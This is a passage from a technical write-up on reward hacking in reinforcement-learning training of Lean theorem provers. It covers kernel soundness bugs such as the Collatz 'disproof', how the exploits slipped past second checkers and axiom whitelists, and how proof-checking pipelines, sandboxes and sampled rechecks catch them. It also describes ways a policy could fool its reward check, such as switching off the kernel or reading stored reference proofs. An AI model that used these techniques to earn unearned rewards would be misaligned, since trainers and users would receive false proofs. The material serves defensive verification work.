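The way such servers work makes timeouts and leftover state a risk, although neither Meituan nor Vamshi and Yang describe a prover exploiting them. If Lean runs out of time, it may return no messages, and a parser that checks only for errors could then accept the proof. Kimina Lean Server also reuses a pool of running Lean processes for many proofs. Since a Lean file can run programs, one submission could in principle change the process that checks the next. If every later proof then passed, whole groups of attempts would earn the same reward, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. Starting a new process for each proof would prevent this, but Lean would then have to load Mathlib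 every time.

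## Bugs in the kernel itself

The exploits described so far bypass the kernel or give it something misleading to check. A soundness bug is worse because the kernel itself accepts an invalid proof. Once it accepts a proof of `False`, any other statement can be proved in one more line. A policy that found such a bug could earn the reward on every statement in its training set, including the false ones.

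The usual checks offer little protection against kernel bugs. `#print axioms` lists only axioms, and a proof that exploits a kernel bug may not need any. When Trail of Bits used a string function to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, the `native_decide` axiom appeared in that list. But the list would look normal for a proof of `False` in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers on valid and invalid proofs. According to the site's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, the proof depends only on `propext`, one of the three axioms that a whitelist permits. Comparing the theorem with the official statement doesn't help, because the statement is unchanged. Replaying the proof doesn't help either, because it uses the same faulty kernel.

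### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean and the independent checker nanoda accepted the proof. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discussed the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. He noted that soundness bugs have turned up in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

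A surprising disproof can also come from a misformalized statement. Kiran Gopinathan ruled that out on 28 July by reducing the argument to a small proof of `False`, which he reported as issue #14576 in Lean's public bug tracker. According to the Lean developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a fix an hour after the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and they released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2.

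### The argument that the kernel never checked

The bug was in the kernel's handling of inductive types. To define an inductive type, one lists its constructors, which are the ways to build its elements. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, uses trees as an example:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree is a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested, because `Tree` appears inside another inductive type, `List`. One can avoid the nesting by defining a special type of list, here called `Forest`, alongside the trees:

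```lean
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | node : Forest → Tree
inductive Forest where
  | empty : Forest
  | add : Tree → Forest → Forest
end
```

Lean's kernel makes a similar change internally. It replaces `List Tree` with an auxiliary type, a copy of `List` specialized to trees, and then checks the copy.

This works for `List` because its only parameter is the type of its elements, which still appears in the copy. But a type can also have a phantom parameter, which doesn't appear in any of its constructors. For example, a list type could take a label that nothing in the list depends on. When the kernel copied such a type, it dropped the label. It then checked only the copy, so it never checked what the original definition had supplied as the label.

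In the Collatz proof, that place held a malformed expression. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes it as a projection applied to a value of an unrelated structure. A projection takes one component out of a structure, so this is like asking for the numerator of a list. The kernel skipped the expression, so it became part of an accepted type, and that type leads to a proof of `False` without any axioms.

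VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* explains that the published proof pads two expressions until their hashes match. A hash is a short code that the kernel uses to compare long expressions quickly. The matching hashes defeat the kernel's caching, which lets the proof reach the fault, but they do not cause the fault.

An ordinary definition in a Lean file can't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks every argument and would report an error. The exploit needs a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean reads the file, to build the definition and send it straight to the kernel. The metaprogram uses the normal `addDecl` function with all kernel checks on, so a search for `debug.skipKernelTC` or `addDeclWithoutChecking` would miss the exploit. Lean's developers call this an implementation bug and say that Lean's underlying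 theory has no such flaw.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that the exploit works even through comparator, which rechecks the proof in a separate process. The bad definition is part of the exported proof, so a clean copy of the same kernel accepts it too. VulnCheck says that an attacker must run a metaprogram in the Lean process, but this is true only of creating the bad definition.

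### How the proof passed a second checker

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, independently of Lean's official C++ kernel. Nanoda reads finished proofs exported from Lean. It did not have the bug with phantom parameters, so it checked the malformed expression that Lean's kernel had skipped.

Older versions of nanoda accepted that expression because of an unrelated bug. A projection names the type of structure it applies to, and these versions did not check that name. The Collatz proof therefore placed a single expression where Lean's kernel would not check it and nanoda would check it but still accept it.

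Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. The Collatz proof passed a week-old version of nanoda, but the latest version would have rejected it. In the account that skybrian quotes, Lean's developers conclude that an independent checker still works as a defence, as long as users keep both programs up to date.

Nobody knows for certain why two bugs in the same obscure area became known within days of each other. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug. If the model had seen the report, publishing a bug in one checker helped someone defeat both checkers, because it supplied one of the two bugs needed.

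### Other kernel bugs that summer

A week before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers repaired another soundness bug, #14484, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. While Lean builds a proof, it uses free variables to stand for temporary assumptions, such as "let h be a proof of P". A finished declaration must not contain any free variables. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later proofs.

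This bug matters less for a harness that rechecks proofs in a separate process. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting it requires a hostile metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Comparator is not vulnerable to the bug. A harness that only reads messages from an ordinary Lean session is exposed to both this bug and the Collatz bug.

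Lean's developers then went through the kernel looking for further faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, including the two fixes already released. Six of them concern known or possible soundness bugs:

| Fix | What it addresses | Soundness bug | Affects comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14498 | Free variables in opaque declarations (Hulin's bug) | Yes | No |
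| #14577 | Unchecked phantom parameters (the Collatz bug) | Yes | Yes |
| #14613 | Universe levels that may turn out to mean `Prop` | Yes | Yes |
| #14609 | A fault in the module system | Yes | No |
| #14616 | Names that clash with the kernel's auxiliary types | Yes | No |
| #14607 | Further checks for free variables | Possibly | No |

The other six changes add safeguards or fix faults that nobody has connected to a false proof. One makes the official kernel compare the structure names in projections.

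Fix #14613 concerns `Prop`, the type of all propositions. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel has to restrict what data users can extract from a proof. If the kernel doesn't recognize that a type is a proposition, a user may be able to extract different data from two "equal" proofs and derive a contradiction. According to the release notes, users who also run an external checker such as nanoda are protected from the bugs that affect comparator.

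The next release fixed three more bugs that allowed proofs of `False`, two in the kernel and one in the code that manages a running program's memory. The Lean Language Reference credits all three reports to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. All three bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they threaten people who check untrusted proofs more than people who write their own.

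Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains one kernel bug. Lean's kernel may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, it stored the equalities it had confirmed and chained them together. It would then accept that A equals C, but only if the two terms had the same hash. The same comparison could therefore succeed at one stage of processing a type and fail at another.

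The test exploits this while the kernel generates the induction rules for a new type. One part of the result takes four arguments but another supplies only three, and the mismatch leads to `False`. The fault was present in every official version from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0 that the arena reports testing. Those kernels generated the same broken rule when they replayed the exported proof, which is direct evidence that replay alone can't detect a kernel bug.

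### What these finds can show

Anyone can run a proof of `False` and see whether a checker accepts it, so an accepted proof is strong evidence of a bug even if an unreliable model helped produce it.

The number of proofs of `False` found for each checker doesn't show which checker is safest. People may search some checkers harder than others, the checkers differ in size and features, and several proofs of `False` can come from one mistake. The Lean Kernel Arena has two that a single kernel change, #14807, rules out. A fair comparison would require searching each checker equally hard and then counting separate faults.

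A lack of reported soundness bugs is weak evidence that a kernel is sound. VulnCheck lists every Lean 4 version before 4.32.2 as vulnerable to the Collatz bug, so a kernel can go through many releases with a soundness bug that nobody has reported.

### How much another kernel helps

*Lean4Lean* (2024) gives the main argument for a separate implementation of the kernel. Soundness bugs are rare and usually lie in areas that developers didn't think to test, so adding tests helps less than one might hope. Someone who writes a new kernel has to decide again how to handle each case, and may correctly handle one that the original developers overlooked. The paper presented lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, which was the first complete Lean 4 checker other than the official one.

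The bugs of 2026 mostly support this argument. Current versions of nanoda reject the Collatz proof and the Lean Kernel Arena's test proofs based on OpenAI's findings. In late November 2026, the arena listed 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accepted none of the 97, and nine other checkers accepted at least one. But many of these tests reproduce known bugs, which developers have had a chance to fix, so the results are weaker evidence about bugs that nobody has found.

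Running a second checker can also be practical. In the arena's measurements, checking all of Mathlib takes about 34 minutes of processor time with the official kernel, 16 with nanoda and 40 with lean4lean. That is far too long to repeat for each attempt in training, so a harness would need a way to check only the new declarations, which can be very quick. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* reports that nanoda rejected the test made from the Collatz proof in 2.5 milliseconds.

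Requiring every checker to agree also excludes some valid proofs. In the arena's tests, lean4lean rejected 7 of 150 valid proofs, while nanoda rejected none but could not process two. During training, each such rejection trains the policy to avoid a sound method.

The protection also depends on how independent the checkers are. Their failures can coincide for several reasons.

**Copied designs.** The Collatz bug was also in lean4lean, because its handling of inductive types is ported from the official kernel. Using a different language did not help, since the copied design lacked the necessary check. Some other checkers are derived directly from existing ones. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental version of nanoda that skips certain comparisons to save time. A harness that ran both nanoda and sonanoda would get less protection than two independently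 written checkers should give.

**Difficult parts of the logic.** Six of the 36 checkers accepted the same invalid proof, which involves a nested type and Lean's rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. The six probably represent about four separate mistakes, because two pairs have similar names (metalean-slow and metalean-fast, nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran). Four developers or teams separately getting the same case wrong would still suggest that parts of the logic are unusually easy to misread.

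**Combined exploits.** The two faults behind the Collatz proof were unrelated, but both checkers accepted the proof because it exploited both faults. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in a million of the invalid proofs that people write by accident, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a trillion. This calculation doesn't apply to proofs selected because both kernels accept them. A training algorithm automatically selects such proofs if the reward requires both kernels to accept, but only once the policy has produced one.

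External checkers can also have bugs. An exported proof includes the rules for computing with each type, and a checker is supposed to derive these rules itself and compare them with the exported ones. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* catches checkers that mistakenly compare the exported rules with themselves. Such a checker would accept any rules, including some that make `False` provable. This is a good reason to require that both the official kernel and the external checker accept a proof.

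A second kernel is most useful if the harness records disagreements. If the official kernel accepts a proof and nanoda rejects it, one of them has a bug or nanoda lacks a feature that the proof needs. Either way, someone should look at the proof before the policy produces many more like it. A reward of 0 alone would stop that exploit from spreading, but the best available warning of a kernel bug would be lost.

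After the Collatz case, the organization that develops Lean said it would invest in more testing and more independent checkers. In the meantime, training teams can reduce the risk by barring the policy from writing metaprograms. The Collatz exploit can't work without one, and a typical olympiad algebra proof doesn't need to define its own.

### Whether a policy has learned one

No reinforcement-learning run is publicly known to have learned to exploit a bug in a proof assistant's kernel. The known cases of kernel bugs come from bug reports, deliberate searches and Kumar's AI-assisted proof. Some of the models involved were very capable, but people used them to find bugs rather than training them with rewards until they found one.

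Current training methods also make such a discovery difficult. The `apply?` exploit in DeepSeek's prover needed only two short elements that can both turn up in ordinary proof attempts. The Collatz exploit needed a metaprogram, an unusual type, a malformed expression in exactly the right place and two matching hashes. Most partial versions would produce an error and receive no reward, so training would not lead the policy toward the full exploit, and GRPO can't reinforce an exploit that never appears in the attempts.

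A kernel bug is easier to exploit once it has been published, because a model whose training data contains the source of the exploit doesn't have to find the bug itself. Lean's bug tracker and test suite are both public. Provers also often run on old versions of Lean. DeepSeek ran provers on versions that have the Collatz bug, and Vamshi and Yang later did the same. A future model could learn the exploit from public text and use it in a harness that still accepts it.

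The lack of known cases is also less reassuring than it would be for placeholders or added axioms. A harness that uses only the official kernel could reward a kernel exploit without any warning, suspicious axiom or failed replay. A sudden rise in the pass rate might reveal the exploit, as it did for Meituan, but one used only occasionally could go unnoticed. Teams that have kept their accepted proofs can look for kernel exploits by rechecking the proofs with a repaired kernel and a current version of nanoda. If either rejects a proof that the old kernel accepted, the team would need to check whether the proof exploits a kernel bug or the versions are incompatible.

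## Checks that prover pipelines run on accepted proofs

Each exploit described so far passes some checks and fails others, so a harness needs several checks, and their order matters. Lean's developers recommend a full procedure for high-risk cases. The Lean Language Reference's chapter on validating proofs lists "unaligned AI" and proof competitions with large rewards among the high-risk cases.

### A strict check, step by step

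The procedure starts with a challenge file, which contains the official statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a submission file, which contains the policy's work. A settings file specifies the target theorem and the permitted axioms.

1. Put the challenge and the settings where the submission can't alter them, before compiling anything the policy wrote.
2. Compile the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the machine.
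3. Export the compiled result as text, in a separate sandboxed process.
4. Look for the target theorem in the export, and reject the submission if it is missing.
5. Compare the theorem's elaborated statement with the official one, along with every definition that the statement depends on.
6. Trace the axioms behind the proof, and reject any that the whitelist doesn't contain.
7. Replay the exported declarations through the kernel, in a process that has never run the policy's code.
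8. Give the same export to an independent checker.

The harness pays the reward only if every step succeeds.

Step 1 comes first because compiling a Lean file can run programs, and such a program could rewrite the challenge to match an easier theorem. The export in step 3 protects the checker. Lean loads compiled files straight into memory and follows the pointers inside without checking them, so a specially crafted file could take control of a checker that loaded it. A text export contains only declarations, and the checker can validate the format as it reads.

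Step 5 compares terms after elaboration because identical text can have different meanings. If we call the false divisibility instance from the earlier example `fakeDvd`, the two versions of "7 divides 10" elaborate roughly to this:

```lean
@Dvd.dvd ℕ Nat.instDvdNat 7 10   -- official statement
@Dvd.dvd ℕ fakeDvd 7 10          -- submission
```

The two terms now look different. If the submission had changed a definition but kept its name, they would still look the same, so the checker also has to compare the definitions the terms use and the definitions those depend on.

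### lean4checker, SafeVerify and comparator

The oldest of the three main tools, lean4checker, only does the replay. By default it can trust imported files, but the `--fresh` option makes it recheck them too. It has no official statement to compare the proved theorem with, accepts any axiom, and loads compiled files without validating their format. The Lean Language Reference recommends it for routine automated testing and as a deterrent to simple attacks.

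SafeVerify compares a submission with the official file. It takes compiled versions of both, replays them, and looks in the submission for each official declaration. According to the tool's documentation page, Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the name, kind and type must match, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. The documentation advises users to compile in a sandbox, because SafeVerify doesn't provide one.

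SafeVerify replays only the submitted file, trusting its imports, and compares only declarations that appear in the official file. Based on that description, a submission could leave out Mathlib, define its own version of a library concept under the original name, and still appear to match the official file. A harness can prevent this by requiring a fixed set of imports.

The other gap concerns definitions the solver is supposed to fill in. SafeVerify lets the submission change any official definition that depends on `sorry`. If a complete function `g` calls an unfinished function `f`, `g` depends on `sorry` too, and the submission can rewrite both. The documentation suggests passing `f` to `g` as an input instead.

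Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, covers the whole procedure. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes how the tool builds and exports both files in a sandbox, compares the statements and everything they depend on, checks the axioms and replays the submission. The independent checker, nanoda, is optional and turned off in the sample configuration, so anyone who copies that configuration has no protection against a fault in Lean's kernel, such as the Collatz bug.

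The comparison also covers some definitions that the statement never mentions. The kernel has built-in rules for certain basic definitions, and a submission that altered one of these could make the rules wrong. Joseph Myers raised this possibility while comparator was in development, and comparator's author, Henrik Böving, conceded that a submission could in principle alter a basic definition that the challenge didn't use. According to its current documentation, comparator always compares the definitions that the kernel treats specially.

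The sandbox stops a submission from changing most files, but lets it read the entire file system. If the harness stored reference proofs on the same machine, a program in the submission could in principle find one and return it. The proof would be valid, so Comparator should accept it, even though the policy had not worked out the proof itself.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of Erdős problems, avoids this by using two containers without network access. The model works in one, with full control of its shell, and comparator runs in the other with a clean copy of Lean. The model can tamper with its own copy of Mathlib, but comparator never uses that copy. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures about integer sequences, applies the same principle with SafeVerify. Only the source text of a submission leaves the model's container.

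A policy also needs somewhere to put helper lemmas. In the layout that Reservoir's *lean eval* describes, the solver writes `Submission.lean` and any helper files, and a fixed file, `Solution.lean`, connects the solver's theorem to the official one. The comparison in step 5 is still necessary because `Solution.lean` imports the solver's work, and a false instance declared in those files without `local` could change how Lean interprets the official statement. Lean's public leaderboard for the benchmark automatically checks submissions with comparator.

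Comparator was hard to set up at first. It needs a Linux sandboxing program called landrun, a requirement that Rute (2025) called onerous in the thread *Does anyone use Comparator?*. Another user in the thread, James Hanson, got comparator to work only after going back to an earlier version of Lean. Kim Morrison then arranged a matching comparator release for each new Lean version, and Reservoir lists releases up to Lean 4.35.0, from October 2026.

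### What each check catches

Text filters and syntax-tree checks restrict how the policy writes a proof, whereas the three tools examine what Lean produces from it. A text filter is the easiest to build. In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (2026) described a harness for 297 unsolved conjectures. It treated warnings as errors, banned 19 words and listed each proof's axioms. Other forum users pointed out that the harness could still accept proofs that only appeared to prove the theorem, and Hatfield agreed to add comparator.

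Word bans are also easy to get around by accident. The Lean Language Reference explains that `decide +native` evaluates a claim in compiled code, as `native_decide` does, and that the tactic `bv_decide` also uses compiled evaluation internally. A filter that bans only the word `native_decide` lets both through, but an axiom whitelist rejects both because each adds an extra axiom.

A syntax-tree check like Meituan's catches false instances and rewritten theorems without needing Lean to elaborate anything. But it may reject a legitimate proof that defines its own notation, whereas comparator would accept such a proof as long as the official statement stayed the same.

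In the table, each check is assumed to run alone on a file that compiles without errors. The text filter bans `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom` and `native_decide`. The syntax-tree check compares the whole file, including its imports, with the official problem and forbids placeholders and the patterns that Meituan found. The axiom whitelist uses `#print axioms` and requires a result for the target theorem.

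| Exploit | Text filter | Syntax tree | Axiom whitelist | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in the submission | caught | caught | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Placeholder in an imported file | missed | missed | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Declared axiom of `False` | caught | caught | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Theorem missing from the environment (`apply?`) | missed | missed | caught | missed | caught | caught |
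| Theorem added without the kernel | missed | partly | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Compiled evaluation | partly | partly | caught | depends on version | caught | caught |
| Rewritten theorem under the same name | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| False local instance | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Library concept redefined after changing imports | missed | caught | missed | missed | possibly missed | caught |
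| Program that attacks the checker's files | missed | partly | missed | missed | missed | caught if the sandbox holds |
| Kernel bug | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught if nanoda rejects it |
| Faulty official statement | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |

Whether lean4checker rejects proofs that use compiled evaluation depends on the Lean version, because Lean 4.29.0 switched these proofs to separate axioms. The Lean Language Reference notes that external checkers couldn't check the older kind of proof, but a plain replay should accept the new axioms. A harness that relied on lean4checker to reject `native_decide` may therefore have lost that protection after an upgrade to that version.

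No single low-compute check catches everything the others miss, but some pairs work well. A syntax-tree check and an axiom whitelist together catch most of the exploits in the table, including every one that Meituan and DeepSeek are known to have encountered in training. The two checks mainly miss kernel bugs and programs that manipulate Lean's environment, though a replay would catch the latter.

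### Would comparator have stopped the `apply?` exploit?

In their audit of Lean benchmarks, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but say it doesn't address the `apply?` bug, because the bug "operated below the tactic layer". This would be a serious gap, since `apply?` is one of the few exploits a trained prover has used.

The claim doesn't fit how comparator works. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the compiled file would not contain the target theorem, so comparator would have nothing to match with the official statement. In later versions, where Lean kept the theorem with a placeholder inside, comparator would find `sorryAx` among the theorem's axioms and reject it.

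Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, had included this case in a list of the exploits he knew of, describing it as "crashing Lean in just the right way so that a theorem isn't added". Böving replied that comparator works from the compiled file and doesn't accept a theorem that isn't in it. He was describing the design and did not report a test on DeepSeek's proofs. But SafeVerify looks for missing theorems in much the same way, and it rejected the faulty miniF2F proof.

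Comparator rejects proofs that use tactics like native_decide because of the axioms those proofs depend on, so it makes no difference which layer of Lean the fault was in. The mistake may come from thinking of comparator as a filter on tactics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it "disallows potentially unsafe tactics like native_decide", but it never checks which tactics a proof uses.

Comparator didn't exist when DeepSeek trained the model, and its releases are tied to recent Lean versions. A team still using Lean 4.9.0 would have to adapt it, as SafeVerify's developer adapted SafeVerify to check DeepSeek's solutions.

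### When strict checks reject honest proofs

A strict comparison can reject a valid proof because of a tiny difference in the statement. Comparator rejects a proof if the original and submitted statements are not identical as terms, even if they are equivalent under Lean's rules. Eric Wieser pointed out that identical text can produce different terms in different files, because Lean reuses small helper definitions whose names depend on what came earlier.

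When Rute proposed an official checker in May 2025, he wrote that a few false rejections would be fine if the tool never accepted a false proof. That rule is sensible for judging finished results, but in training, each false rejection gives a valid proof the same reward as a failed one.

The evidence so far suggests such rejections are uncommon. *OEIS Open* ran comparator on its submissions as a second check. Comparator confirmed every solution that SafeVerify had accepted, except those to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory.

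Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, had general-purpose models write Lean proofs and ran SafeVerify on those that compiled without `sorry`. SafeVerify rejected 31 of 234 proofs from Claude Opus 4.5, 6 of 45 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2 of 92 from GPT-5.1-codex, mostly because they used `native_decide`. Sonnet also sometimes added axioms after Patel had told it not to.

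Some of these uses were harmless, such as calculating that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In another case, the model's entire proof of a Putnam problem was one call to `native_decide`. The problem asks how many pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10} have a certain property, and there are 1,048,576 pairs to try. SafeVerify rejects both kinds of proof, so its rejection rate doesn't measure cheating.

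### Why training often uses a weaker check

Böving found that comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof of an Erdős problem. He guessed that AI training would need a result in about a second or less. Axiom Math offers a hosted version, and an example in its documentation (*comparator*) takes 6.4 seconds to check that 2 + 2 = 4. Axiom Math describes this service as a slower, more thorough alternative to its usual check.

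Böving's 20 seconds included rechecking Mathlib, though the official kernel takes about 34 minutes to recheck all of Mathlib. The time was probably shorter because comparator exports only what the target theorem depends on. A log Hanson posted shows comparator exporting the target theorem and the permitted axioms by name.

Making 32 attempts at each of the 9,600 training statements that He and colleagues used would produce 307,200 attempts. Checking them all at 20 seconds each would take about 1,700 core-hours. The actual time would be lower because, as Rute noted, only proofs that compile need the strict check. A team with the budget to train a large model can probably afford this much processor time.

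The delay is harder to avoid. Jannis Limperg explained in Rute's thread that expensive GPUs sit idle until the rewards for a batch of proofs arrive. This matters less if the system can keep generating attempts while it waits, as Meituan's asynchronous training system does. But Meituan's prover also calls the compiler during an attempt, so a slow check there could delay the same attempt several times.

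Participants in the thread suggested two ways to speed up the check. Limperg proposed trusting a compiled copy of Mathlib and keeping it loaded between proofs. Böving described having the exporter export each trusted library theorem as an axiom and add it to the whitelist, so the kernel can skip its proof. He was reluctant to build this into comparator, because passing the official tool would then mean more than one thing. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name.

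ByteDance's Seed-Prover team checked its proofs in stages. Thomas Zhu, who worked on Seed-Prover, told Rute that the team had used neither comparator nor SafeVerify. For its benchmark results, the team first required that each proof compile without errors or `sorry` warnings and use only Lean's three standard axioms. For final submissions, it also checked that the proved statement was equivalent to the official one under Lean's rules. This check produced a few false alarms, which the team inspected by hand. In some, an extra line in the file's header had changed how Lean read the statement.

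The first stage would accept a false local instance or a rewritten theorem. The second should catch both. As Zhu described them, though, neither stage includes a replay, so a theorem that a program added without the kernel's approval could pass. Zhu was describing how the team checked benchmark results, not how it assigned rewards in training.

If training uses a weak check and evaluation uses a strong one, the published score can be correct even though the model has learned to exploit the weak one. Rute gave the example of a model that switches the kernel off after its proof passes the tactics but fails the kernel. He thought the trainers might never notice if this happened rarely. The strict check at evaluation would reject such proofs, and the model would appear slightly weaker than it could have been. Someone who later used the model with a simpler harness would receive the false proofs.

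Trainers can reduce this risk without running the strict check on everything. GRPO gives the largest advantage to a lone success in a group of failures, so the strict check matters most for those successes. Checking them would cover a first exploit on a statement the policy can't yet prove, and trainers could skip easy statements where most attempts succeed.

### Catching exploits that the checks missed

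A sudden rise in the pass rate, like the one Meituan noticed, is the easiest warning sign to check, but it only reveals exploits that spread widely. In DeepSeek's PutnamBench attempts, the `apply?` exploit was far too rare to show up in an overall pass rate.

Rechecking a random sample of accepted proofs can find rarer exploits. If a fraction $p$ of accepted proofs are exploits that the strict check would catch, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none is

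$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a fraction $p$ of accepted proofs use an exploit, a random sample of about $3/p$ proofs has a 5% chance of missing it. To detect an exploit behind 0.5% of accepted proofs at that level, a team would need to recheck about 600. At 20 seconds each, that takes a little over three hours on one core, which is short enough to repeat throughout training. Detecting exploits at DeepSeek's apparent rate would require a larger sample, or one drawn only from statements that the policy rarely solves.

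The share of sampled proofs that fail is also worth tracking over time. A constant share may reflect false rejections or a habit such as using `native_decide`. If the share rises, the policy is probably learning what the fast check lets through.

After a team finds an exploit and repairs the reward, it must decide how much training to discard. Meituan went back to the checkpoint at step 80, where the surge had begun. A later checkpoint keeps more genuine progress but may also keep the exploit. A team can choose by having each saved checkpoint attempt the same few hundred statements, running the strict check on the results, and returning to the last checkpoint whose failure rate is no higher than the original model's.

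Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't remove exploits from stored training data. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes a pipeline that saves a finished proof only if it compiles and passes the syntax-tree check, then trains later versions of the model on the saved proofs. For initial training, it keeps one response per problem and favors those that are shorter or use fewer tool calls. This is a reasonable way to avoid rambling proofs, but an exploit that passed both checks would often be the shortest response.

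The pipeline also stops generating new responses to a problem once every attempt has passed for two or more rounds in a row. If an exploit always worked on a problem, the pipeline would drop that problem, and the model would get no further chance to produce an honest proof of it. After repairing a check, a team using such a pipeline needs to recheck the stored proofs, delete those that fail, and start generating responses to the affected problems again. If an earlier checkpoint had already trained on the deleted proofs, the team would have to return to a checkpoint from before that training.

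Rechecking an old proof requires a checker for the Lean version it was written in, because a newer version may reject a valid proof if the library theorems it uses have changed. SafeVerify has separate versions for the published solutions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover, which use Lean 4.9.0, 4.15.0 and 4.14.0 respectively. Outsiders can use these to audit the published solutions, but only the developers can recheck the proofs that earned rewards during training.

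## Isabelle and the HOL family

Lean's kernel checks a finished proof term and stores it, so another program can recheck it later. Isabelle and the HOL systems, such as HOL Light and HOL4, normally store no proof. They descend from Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s proof assistant, and rely on the type system of the programming language ML to protect their theorems. This design rules out some exploits that work in Lean but leaves trainers with less to recheck.

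### Theorems as a protected type

Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, trace the design to Robin Milner, whose early experiments kept running out of memory. Milner declared an abstract type called `thm`. Programs outside the kernel can hold and read values of this type, but they can create them only with the functions that the kernel provides, which are the rules of the logic. Here is a toy version in OCaml, the dialect of ML that HOL Light uses:

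```ocaml
module type Kernel = sig
  type thm
  val assume : term -> thm      (* from p, make the theorem p ⊢ p *)
  val mp : thm -> thm -> thm    (* from ⊢ p ⟹ q and ⊢ p, make ⊢ q *)
  val concl : thm -> term       (* read a theorem's conclusion *)
end
```

The signature hides how the kernel represents a `thm`, so the compiler rejects outside code that tries to build one directly. To prove q, a program can obtain theorems for "p implies q" and for p and pass both to `mp`, which raises an error if they don't match. The resulting theorem contains q but not the steps used to prove it. Even a badly wrong tactic doesn't make the system unsound, because it has to call the same kernel functions as all other code.

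PVS, a proof assistant without such a kernel, had more trouble. Paulson and colleagues quote two of its users, who in 1998 cited four bug reports containing proofs that true equals false. The two kept using PVS partly because people hardly ever ran into these bugs by accident, and the two knew of only one case. That is less reassuring in reinforcement learning, where training can reinforce a single accidental success.

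The LCF design makes rechecking harder. A Lean replay loads finished terms and never runs the submitted file's tactics. In an LCF system, a trainer normally has to rerun the proof script, including any programs inside it, through the same kernel. Isabelle can record proof terms if a user asks for them, but Makarius (2019), in *oracle/thm dependencies for class instantiations*, reported that exporting them still caused problems even for Isabelle's main library. (Makarius is the Wenzel mentioned above, and his code changes appear under the name wenzelm.) *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) presents a proof checker for the logic underneath Isabelle, which a trainer could use to check proofs independently if the harness records the terms.

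### Placeholders and axioms in Isabelle

Isabelle's reference manual calls `sorry` a "fake proof". The code behind it, in Makarius's *Pure/skip_proof.ML*, registers an oracle, a procedure whose answers Isabelle accepts as theorems without deriving them. This oracle takes a proposition and returns it unchanged as a theorem.

Isabelle accepts `sorry` only in interactive sessions or when the `quick_and_dirty` setting is on. An ordinary batch build therefore rejects it, whereas Lean only warns. But a policy that writes the whole file can turn the setting on with the line `declare [[quick_and_dirty]]`.

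Trainers shouldn't turn the setting on themselves to save time. When it is on, Isabelle also skips the proofs behind some function and datatype definitions, so properly proved theorems about those functions look as though they used `sorry`. Even a theorem that a constant function has the same value at 5 and 7 can fail a check for placeholders.

The kernel tags every theorem that an oracle produces, and the tag passes to any theorem derived from it. The command `thm_oracles` prints the tags:

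```isabelle
lemma helper: "(2::nat) = 5"
  sorry

theorem target: "(2::nat) = 5"
  by (rule helper)

thm_oracles target
```

The output lists the `sorry` oracle, although `sorry` doesn't appear in the proof of `target`. According to *added command 'thm_oracles'* (wenzelm, 2019), the command covers everything the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. A harness should allow only oracles on an approved list. Banning `sorry`'s oracle by name is fragile, because its name is `Pure.skip_proofs` in Makarius's announcement but `skip_proof` in the source file.

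Until August 2019, the tags had a gap. In Isabelle, a type class is a collection of types that share certain operations and properties. A user adds a type to a class by proving that it has those properties, and could skip that proof with `sorry`. This example adapts one from Makarius's announcement:

```isabelle
class single =
  fixes U :: 'a
  assumes only: "x = U"

instance nat :: single sorry

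theorem two_eq_five: "(2::nat) = 5"
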